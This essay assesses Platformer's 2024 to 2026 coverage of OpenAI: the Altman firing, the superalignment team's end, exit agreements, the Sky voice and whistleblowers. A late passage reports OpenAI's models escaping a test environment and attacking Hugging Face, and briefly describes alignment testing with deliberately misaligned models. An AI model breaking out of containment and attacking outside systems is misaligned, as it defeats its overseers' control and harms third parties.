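# Platformer's coverage of OpenAI's safety departures and restructuring, 2024 to 2025

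## What is Platformer, and what was happening at OpenAI when it wrote?

Platformer is an independent newsletter about technology companies, which the journalist Casey Newton founded in 2020 and still edits. In 2024 and 2025, Newton covered several problems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: the departure of its long-term safety research leaders, the contracts that kept former staff from criticising it, and its plan to weaken the control of the nonprofit that ran the business. These followed a crisis in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days.

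Newton came to Platformer from The Verge, a technology news site where he had worked for seven years. His earlier newsletter, The Interface, had more than 20,000 readers. In the post that announced Platformer, he argued that a publication that did not depend on the big platforms for traffic or advertising might see them more clearly. It would instead charge readers $10 a month or $100 a year for four issues a week, and anyone could read one issue a week for free. Platformer first covered social networks and democracy. It added AI later, initially when news from the social networks was slow.

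In a 2022 anniversary post, Newton wrote that Platformer had just under 75,000 readers, up from about 24,000 when he left The Verge, and that thousands of them paid. In *About Platformer*, he later put the readership above 200,000 and listed executives at Facebook, Google and Apple among the subscribers. The newsletter had no advertisements in 2022, but by May 2024 it was running messages from sponsors. Under Platformer's *Ethics policy*, companies that Newton covers may not advertise, so OpenAI has no advertising money to withdraw. Some subscription money presumably still comes from the industry, because at the launch Newton urged readers at tech companies to charge their subscriptions to their employers. Relying on subscriptions also creates an incentive to publish what attracts subscribers. Newton wrote in 2022 that most surges in sign-ups followed a scoop or a piece of analysis that resonated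 with readers, though he also said that a patient column on a tricky child-safety case brought in 29 paying readers within a day.

An issue from this period usually opens with a first-person column by Newton, often in numbered parts. The second half is a list of news links under the headings "Governing" and "Industry", each a sentence or two long, with the reporter and outlet in brackets. The issue ends with a few jokes from social media. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (June 4, 2024) follows this format exactly. Newton kept to it, with variations, until the spring of 2026, when he dropped the long list of links and the fixed schedule.

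### Reporting and commentary

Newton explained that change in Platformer in late April 2026. He wrote that his work had leaned toward news analysis because a daily deadline leaves time to make sense of a story but not to uncover one. He wanted to do more original reporting, partly because he expected AI systems to take over the summarising and, in time, some of the analysis.

Newton could do original reporting on OpenAI when he had the time. For Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, in late November 2023, he spent several days talking to people close to the company and its board. He reported that Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, and that the board had considered Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of Salesforce, for a seat well before the crisis. Reuters had described a letter in which staff researchers warned the directors of a dangerous discovery,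 but Newton's sources told him that the board never received such a letter about Q*, the AI model at the centre of the rumours. Newton names none of his sources, so readers have to take his reporting on trust.

Platformer's 2024 columns mostly comment on facts that others had made public. *OpenAI loses its voice*, published on May 20, draws on several such sources. NPR had published a statement by the actress Scarlett Johansson, who objected to a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers. Vox had uncovered the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. The departing safety researchers had made public statements, in which some explained their departures and others declined to. To these Newton adds his own argument, an unanswered request for comment, and a recollection that Altman had once told him OpenAI would not pursue AI tools that doubled as romantic companions. The June 4 column similarly relies on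 an open letter and a New York Times story about the people behind it.

Platformer did some of its own reporting that season. Between those two columns, it ran a piece on OpenAI under the line "Some fresh reporting on who knew what and when". In 2026, Newton also broke a story with Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, about a group of seven whose job had been to promote the company's stated purpose. But when a 2024 column states a fact about OpenAI's contracts or staff, the evidence generally comes from Vox, the Times or the employees themselves, and a reader who doubts the fact can check it there. Newton is responsible for the judgments he based on those facts.

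### Newton's ties

Newton relied on reporting by Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist with whom he hosted the Times podcast Hard Fork from October 2022 until 2026. (Platformer's *About* page dates the show from 2021, but Newton's anniversary post announced the first episode for October 7, 2022.) The two now host Machine Gods, a show from NPR, according to Newton's biography page, *Casey Newton*. Roose wrote the Times story that the June 4 column discusses. In the column, Newton introduces him as "handsome podcaster Kevin Roose", a joke that regular readers would have caught but a newcomer might have missed, and adds no formal disclosure.

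That was consistent with Newton's policy, which is to mention the podcast when he writes about the Times as an institution, but not each time he links to one of its stories. He applies the same rule to Vox Media, which owns The Verge and Vox, because he holds stock options in the company from his years as an employee. Neither interest gives him an obvious motive to treat OpenAI harshly or leniently. If they matter, it is because a writer may more readily trust the work of friends and former colleagues.

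Newton's connection to Anthropic is a more serious matter, since the company makes the chatbot Claude and competes directly with OpenAI. In the version of his ethics policy dated February 21, 2026, Newton writes that his boyfriend started work there as a software engineer in January 2025. Newton says his boyfriend found the job independently and that Anthropic did not know of the relationship during the application. His boyfriend does not act as a source or pass on confidential information. The couple live together and became engaged in February 2026. They share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate. Newton promises to link to this disclosure at the top of any column that is mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry in general.

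Newton's tie to Anthropic is a reason for some care with what he wrote about OpenAI from January 2025 onward, but not for discounting his columns from the previous spring. The columns of May 20 and June 4, 2024 do not mention Anthropic, and by Newton's account his boyfriend's job there was still more than half a year away. An older, undated copy of Platformer's *Ethics Policy*, from after the newsletter moved to the publishing service Ghost in January 2024, covers the podcast and the stock options but does not mention Anthropic either. By 2026 Newton was disclosing the tie in his coverage. The report on the mission alignment team opens with the sentence "My boyfriend works at Anthropic", and the late April column refers to him as Newton's fiancé.

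### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in much of his criticism Newton compares the company with what it was then. In its founding announcement of December 11, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a research organisation with no need to earn a financial return. Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever its research director and Greg Brockman its chief technology officer. Backers had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

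In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a column of November 20, 2023, Newton recounts that OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit after weighing two alternatives. They saw no feasible way to get a government project started, and they rejected an ordinary startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. Newton added a correction the next day saying it was unclear whether the founders ever raised the full $1 billion.

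Training large language models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit above it. OpenAI called the arm a "capped-profit" company because each investor agreed to a limit on returns, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment. TechCrunch explained at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after the stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake went on to return $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $500 million. The cap would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever made, which was the case its founders were worried about.

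The rules on control, which mattered sooner, put the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole enterprise and let only a minority of directors hold a financial stake in the for-profit arm. Only directors without a stake could vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Newton wrote in November 2023 that the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development".

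### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. The three outsiders were not a majority, so they needed an insider's support to remove Altman, and Sutskever sided with them.

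On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was out. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities, but it gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chairman, resigned in solidarity with Altman.

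Altman's removal surprised Newton, who had interviewed him for Hard Fork two days earlier at Altman's suggestion. Newton's column the following Monday described the growing number of explanations offered over the weekend. Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the intellectual work that people can do) for the benefit of all humanity, and some employees took this to mean that the company was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then said the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or a problem with finances or safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in on Sunday to replace Murati, also denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter threatening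 to quit, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a research division of their own, and Sutskever had apologised for his part in the removal.

The board gave in on Tuesday night and agreed to Altman's return as CEO. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) was published before 2 a.m. New York time on November 22. D'Angelo kept his seat, Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat on what OpenAI called its new initial board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and the new directors agreed to commission an independent investigation. Newton reported that the old board had won these concessions by holding out. He still judged that the directors had failed entirely as stewards of the institution, although they were right to worry about the terms on which companies build AI.

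Details of the lack of candour came out slowly. Toner gave some in a podcast interview in late May 2024, about a week after Newton's column on the safety departures. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in 2025, in an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Newton devoted a Platformer column to it, *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, and the blogger asator reproduces the central passage in *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?* According to Hagey, Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He also had not told the directors that he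 personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment vehicle. He explained his ownership as a temporary arrangement for tax purposes. Hagey also reports that Altman lied to Sutskever to try to push Toner off the board. Newton thought this account settled what the board had meant.

The new directors disagreed. They replied to Toner in 2024 that they had found Altman highly forthcoming, and they cited a review led by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Hagey's account does not quite contradict that finding, since the complaint was about honesty and no one has shown that the board acted over a dispute about how dangerous a particular product was. But Altman allegedly misreported, among other things, whether a safety panel had approved changes to a model, and a board whose purpose was safe development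 could hardly do its job without accurate answers to such questions.

### Dates, November 2023 to October 2025

- November 17, 2023: OpenAI's board removes Altman.
- November 21, 2023: OpenAI agrees to take Altman back.
- May 14, 2024: Sutskever announces his departure.
- May 17, 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of the superalignment team, resigns.
- May 18, 2024: Altman apologises over the exit agreements.
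- June 4, 2024: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter.
- September 25, 2024: Murati announces her departure, and Altman names a leader for the new mission alignment team.
- October 28, 2025: OpenAI's nonprofit takes the name OpenAI Foundation.

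## What did Newton conclude from the end of the superalignment team and the exit agreements?

In *OpenAI loses its voice*, his Platformer column of May 20, 2024, Newton concluded that OpenAI had become a different company since Altman's return as chief executive. He wrote that it had once presented commercial success as secondary to a public-spirited purpose, and was now telling "a story about winning at all costs". Most of his evidence came from the previous week. The actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, both leaders of the superalignment team left, and Vox revealed the contracts that kept former employees quiet. Newton began with Johansson's accusation, which later reporting weakened more than the rest of his case.

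### The voice called Sky

OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices in September 2023, and many users thought one of them, Sky, sounded like Johansson. She had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, which Altman has called his favourite movie. Johansson said in her statement that Altman had asked to use her voice and she had declined. He contacted her agent again in May 2024, two days before OpenAI demonstrated a warmer, more flirtatious version of Sky. After the demonstration, he posted the film's title on X. Johansson's lawyers wrote to ask how OpenAI had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it on Sunday, May 19.

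Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told reporters that the company did not intend the resemblance, and her colleague Joanne Jang attributed the dispute to "some confusion". Newton did not believe them. He wrote that Altman wanted a real-life *Her*, Johansson refused, and OpenAI "proceeded anyway with a voice as similar to hers as it could get". Later in the column he called Sky a "Johansson voice clone".

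Newton had no evidence from inside the casting process. He inferred OpenAI's intention from its request to Johansson, her refusal and the voice's resemblance to hers, and he assumed that she had refused before OpenAI created the voice. But within days the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The article also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting call asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging voices. According to the actress's agent, OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or the film. The Post's reporters listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's.

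OpenAI supplied the documents and the agent spoke anonymously, so some of this comes from interested parties. But the Post also interviewed casting directors, and the recordings are hard to dismiss. Sky was not a clone of Johansson, and OpenAI did not look for a substitute after she turned the company down.

A weaker version of the charge is still plausible. Even if the casting call didn't name Johansson, the people judging the auditions could have preferred someone who sounded like her. Jang told the Post that Murati alone made the choice and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson would still count against OpenAI in court, because the company would have to explain why it called her two days before the demonstration. The likeness also can't have surprised OpenAI. The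 Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an article from the voices' first release that had already made the comparison. OpenAI kept Sky for about eight more months, and then Altman drew attention to the likeness himself. Newton could have made that complaint on May 20 without claiming anything about how OpenAI chose the voice.

The mistake matters for the rest of the column because Newton used the dispute to question Altman's honesty. He thought the old board's charge that Altman was not "consistently candid" was "worth revisiting in light of Johansson's experience". But on the day the column appeared, Altman told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had cast Sky's actress before any outreach to Johansson, and the Post's records support his account. The exit agreements turned out to be a better test of his candour.

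### The exit agreements

Newton conceded that the week's departures might matter more than the voice. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-leader of the superalignment team, announced on May 14 that he was leaving. He had not worked at the company since the November crisis. Newton called his farewell "anodyne" and wrote that Sutskever "said only" that he would work on a personally meaningful project.

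The blogger thezvi reprinted Sutskever's whole message in *OpenAI*. In it, Sutskever also wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Murati and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that he was not leaving over safety. Newton should have quoted the line, since it is evidence against his thesis.

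Newton asked why Sutskever had not explained himself, and answered with Vox's report on the exit agreements. Kelsey Piper uncovered the agreements for Vox, though the column credits only the publication. Newton implied that a contract kept Sutskever quiet. That is possible, but he offered no evidence that Sutskever had signed one, and a contract that forbids criticism would not have required Sutskever to praise the management.

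Piper explained the mechanism in posts that thezvi quotes. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that for many was worth more than their salary. New employees signed paperwork under which OpenAI would cancel their units, including vested ones they had already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, and the employees Piper spoke to had given that requirement little thought.

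The release that OpenAI actually gave departing staff went much further. It barred them for life from criticising the company, even using public information, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. A former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor could have been in breach. OpenAI also kept leverage over staff who signed, because they could sell their units only at events it held, and it could refuse to let them take part.

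Piper's second story, on May 22, described how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. According to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, two people had seven days to sign before the documents expired. Another refused the first version and sought a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him it could prevent him from selling it. Most people signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, did not, and by thezvi's account he gave up equity that was 85 percent of his family's net worth.

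Altman apologised on Saturday, May 18. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He wrote of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Newton mentions the apology in a parenthesis but leaves out the denial.

The documents in Piper's second story made the denial harder to accept. Business Insider reports that Altman signed one of them, the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper read those papers as giving the company very wide discretion. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement itself. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the terms, but not that he read them, since chief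 executives sign many corporate papers that lawyers give them.

That excuse was less plausible for Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, so even by that account OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before Vox published. Kwon had also signed a separation letter which, as the blogger Hasnain quotes it, plainly required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

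Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later went further than Vox had. In an April 2025 court declaration, he said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, which the lawsuit could make less valuable. His declaration shows that at least one insider did not believe the apology. Goldman reports no new document that proves him right, so the signatures remain the stronger evidence.

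OpenAI gave way on May 23, three days after Newton's column. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the company's message telling former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. On its face, that covered people like Kokotajlo. OpenAI also released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", and said it would remove the language from future exit papers. The exception left some people bound, so Bloomberg described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

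Newton's May 20 summary of the agreements was accurate, and the documents published two days later further supported it. He was also right to treat the agreements as serious even though OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, because an employee with seven days to decide could not know whether the company would carry out the threat.

### The team and its promised computing power

OpenAI had announced the superalignment team on July 5, 2023. The team's goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in line with human intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that this was hard because existing methods depended on people judging a model's behaviour, and people would not be able to judge a system much smarter than themselves.

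The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work, which would require a large supply of chips. To do this, the researchers would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that their tests caught them.

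OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Newton describes this as 20 percent of the company's "scarce and critical computing power", which sounds like an ongoing fifth of all its compute. The promise was smaller, because it covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total was growing fast. Zack Stein-Perlman, in a comment that thezvi quotes, noted that this might be quite little by 2027.

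Newton did not say whether the team had received its share of computing power. A day later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got anything close to 20 percent. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

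OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could have pointed out that the promise had no schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 5 percent a year or, say, 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. If it meant the latter, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise after ten months. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, so other groups could in principle still have used it. But Kahn's sources say that OpenAI routinely refused requests for computing power from a team it had called its "chief basic research bet", and in May 2024 the company disbanded that team. The sources are anonymous, and Kahn reports that they feared for their jobs or their vested equity. The exit agreements thus made it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had kept its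 promise.

Leike first announced his departure with the words "I resigned", then explained it publicly in a series of posts on Friday, May 17. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for "quite some time". He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Newton quotes Leike's best-known line, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By Kahn's count, about 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI told them it was dissolving the group and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company said other teams would carry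 on the work.

In his first reply to Leike, Altman conceded, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Newton omits this and discusses only the long statement that Altman and Brockman issued the next day, which in his view "gestured toward building things responsibly" without directly addressing Leike's criticism. His assessment is mostly fair. In the full text, published in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they list past work, such as the safety preparations for GPT-4, and promise "rigorous testing" and "world-class security". They do not mention the 20 percent or explain why OpenAI disbanded the team. They do touch on the complaint about products, saying they would accept later release dates if a model had not met their safety bar.

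The statement also contains an argument that Newton passes over. Altman and Brockman wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", which Kahn took to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Axios describes a related belief at OpenAI, that releasing AI widely and early exposes its flaws while there is time to fix them. Someone who held these views might give the superalignment team less computing power and still care about safety. But if that was the reason, OpenAI should have said that it had changed its mind about the promise, and it did not.

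### Newton's causal argument

Newton traces the team's decline to the failed attempt to remove Altman. He writes that people blamed the firing on safety advocates, which led to "wide disparagement of AI safety efforts". Newton says this blame was mistaken, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour. Given the disparagement, he writes, it "perhaps should not be surprising" that safety work lost priority after Altman returned.

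That is too simple, because the board's distrust of Altman extended to safety-relevant information, as Lawfare points out. But the causal argument can still hold, because if colleagues blamed the safety researchers for nearly destroying the company, those researchers would have lost influence whether or not the blame was fair.

It is harder to establish whether they did lose influence in this way. Newton quotes nobody at OpenAI who says so and relies instead on the team's decline after Altman came back. Kahn's reporting gives him some support, since five sources said access to computing power got worse after November. Another source disagreed and said the shortage had plagued the team from the start.

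Kahn's sources also offer a more specific explanation. They said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and that he had no part in its work after Thanksgiving. His absence could explain the team's trouble even if nobody at the company had come to think worse of safety research in general. The two explanations overlap, because Sutskever lost his position by voting against Altman. But if the trouble was only the loss of Sutskever, safety staff elsewhere in the company should have had less reason to leave.

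Many of them left anyway. Thezvi counted seven safety researchers who had gone in about six months, although OpenAI had dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, said in the week of the column that she had quit too. Gizmodo reported that she shared Leike's concerns and added others about accountability and the enforcement of policies. Fortune (2024) reported that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". This evidence favours Newton's broader explanation, though most of the testimony comes from people who had already lost faith in the company.

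Newton also oversimplifies the timing when he opens by saying that OpenAI "hasn't been the same company" since Altman's return. Leike said that his team had struggled for computing power over the past few months, but that safety had been losing out to products "over the past years". By his account, the second problem began well before Altman was fired. Newton partly concedes this near the end of the column, when he dates the change to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and says only that it became much more pronounced after Altman came back. This later account fits Leike's better.

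Newton supports the claim about "winning at all costs" with examples from OpenAI's business. The company had timed its demonstration for the eve of Google's developer conference. Its technology was in new Microsoft computers and would probably soon be in Apple's products, and by one estimate its mobile revenue rose 22 percent on the day of the demonstration. Newton admits that some turmoil is normal in a fast-growing startup, but says OpenAI's founders never meant it to be a typical one.

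Commercial success alone cannot show that a company will sacrifice anything to get it. OpenAI's refusal of the superalignment team's requests for computing power is better evidence, but Newton did not yet have Kahn's account of it. He was also too quick to write that the only consequence for OpenAI so far was "a torrent of aggrieved social media posts". By then the company had withdrawn Sky and promised to change its exit agreements, and by the end of the week public pressure had forced it to release most of its former employees from their obligation to stay silent.

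## How did Newton judge the employees who spoke out?

Newton thought the employees who warned about OpenAI in June 2024 had offered little evidence but should be free to say what they knew. He said so in his June 4 Platformer column, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, on the same day that thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI.

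### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

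The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees could fill the gap, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

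- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also take concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
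- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the request about criticism in May, when it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The request about confidential information was more radical because it would sometimes let employees break a promise of secrecy. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

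### Thin charges and a right to speak

Newton warned readers not to expect "jaw-dropping allegations". In the New York Times story about the group, he found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, who said some staff thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. The company denied this. Newton also objected that people who sign such letters do not connect their "high-level hand-wringing" to their companies' products and decisions, and say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice.

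Newton acknowledged that the agreements employees had signed might explain why the charges felt thin. He also wrote that, as a journalist, he sympathized with people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, since journalists often do the same. He concluded that if employees of an AI company were worried about what was coming, they should be able to talk about it "now, and in the open".

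These two judgments are mostly compatible. If a contract stops employees from giving evidence, the lack of evidence in their letter is a very weak sign that they have none. Employees with alarming documents and employees with only vague worries would have to write much the same thing. Readers can tell them apart only if the employees are allowed to speak, and the argument for allowing it does not depend on their being right.

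But confidentiality can't excuse everything that Newton found missing, because people can describe how a careful AI company would behave without revealing secrets. Some safety advocates can fairly be criticized for omitting such a description, but the criticism is weaker for this letter, which was about how employees can raise concerns. The signatories made four quite specific requests on that subject, and Newton never listed them. He also qualified his own conclusion less than they did, since he did not discuss trade secrets or when staff should try an internal channel first.

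Newton should also have distinguished more clearly between non-disparagement agreements and confidentiality agreements, which forbid people from revealing what the company has not made public. Kokotajlo had not signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, so he was free to tell the Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. The letter also dealt with confidential information because ending non-disparagement agreements would not have freed anyone to publish the internal evidence for such a charge.

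Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing gained support in 2025, when Keach Hagey's account of Altman's dismissal also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety panel it shared with OpenAI. Newton could not have known this in June 2024, and he reported Microsoft's denial accurately. But it is a mistake to judge an employee's charge by how little the employee can prove when, as in this case, the charge concerns a lapse in a private approval process and the companies hold the records.

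### Aschenbrenner's paper and Newton's change of tone

Newton preferred another document published that day, a 165-page paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner was a former member of the superalignment team, and OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking. The paper traced a path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and described its dangers, including the difficulty of aligning such a system with human intentions. Newton admitted that the paper's hypotheses could not yet be tested, but he found it hard to read without concluding that AI companies should prioritise alignment research.

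This preference is somewhat inconsistent with his criticism of the letter, because he had faulted the signatories for a lack of evidence and then praised a long forecast that nobody could yet test. The paper did explain its reasoning at length, so readers could see which steps they doubted. But it was a different kind of document, and a better forecast of superintelligence would not have helped Newton judge whether OpenAI was listening to its staff.

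In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi reports that Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident and received an official warning from human resources for doing so. He also said that OpenAI questioned him about the superalignment team's loyalty before firing him. This is only one side of a dispute over a dismissal, but it is the kind of specific allegation that Newton had found missing, and Newton's column does not include it.

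Newton was impatient partly because the harms from AI so far seemed minor to him. He wrote that the safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" over the past year, when the harms from large language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". OpenAI had just published its first account of covert influence operations that used its products, and he thought it revealed little. He did acknowledge some present harms, including deepfakes of women and deepfakes in elections and schools. But the signatories were mainly asking for a way to warn about systems that could become much more dangerous, and the failures of 2024's chatbots were weak evidence of how dangerous those systems might be.

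Newton's tone changed within months. In December 2024, after attending a conference in Berkeley with AI engineers, safety researchers and people who had worked in government, he wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer. In the subtitle, he said that evidence was mounting that AI was "real and dangerous". His boyfriend didn't start working at Anthropic until the following month, so the job itself can't explain the change, though he may already have been applying.

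By the spring of 2026, Newton was criticising others for an attitude he had sometimes shown himself. The Trump administration had begun to consider reviewing new models before their release, largely because Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at developing cyberattacks. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Newton wrote that officials now realised safety concerns were "no mere hand-wringing". He was answering Vice President JD Vance, who had used "hand-wringing" in a speech in Paris, but Newton had also used the word to describe the whistleblowers' complaints in 2024.

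That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a subtitle on August 31, Newton noted that the industry was begging for a slowdown and asked, "Maybe we should listen?" On September 8, in the subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), he called the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but said it would be foolish to ignore them. Two days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he wrote that their warnings could be marketing, an attempt to shift blame or a bid for favourable regulation, but he thought people should take them seriously anyway.

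Newton had therefore changed his view of the danger more than his view of the employees who warned of it. The *Vibe shift* column also discussed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. In 2024 Newton had expected readers to interpret the whistleblowers' letter according to what they already believed about AI safety. Now he wrote that an employee's warning had brought AI safety to the centre of conversation.

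### The cycle of safety teams

In the June 2024 column, Newton also argued more generally about why such employees speak out, describing a pattern he said he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards into its products and prioritises their work for a while. Executives then lose interest, commercial incentives take over, and the team gradually loses its funding. Some of its members complain to a reporter or sign an open letter. The company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

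His examples fit only loosely. Frances Haugen, the Meta whistleblower, went public in 2021, after the company had broken up the civic integrity team she worked on. At Google, the trouble became public when the company forced out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and Newton conceded that this was "a slightly different version" of the story. Like Meta, OpenAI had dissolved its team, superalignment, before the Right to Warn letter appeared. The order of events matters if the claim is that companies break up teams in response to criticism, but less so if it is that safety teams tend to lose out when they compete with products for money and attention.

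Companies also have a reason to spread safety work across teams, since someone who works alongside the people building a model may well catch a problem sooner than someone in a separate department. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google and Meta argued for doing safety work throughout the company rather than in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a place in decisions. OpenAI refused computing power to its superalignment team, so a separate team does not guarantee resources, but outsiders could at least see that the company had not kept a particular promise. It is much harder to check whether a company has cut safety work when that work is spread across all its teams.

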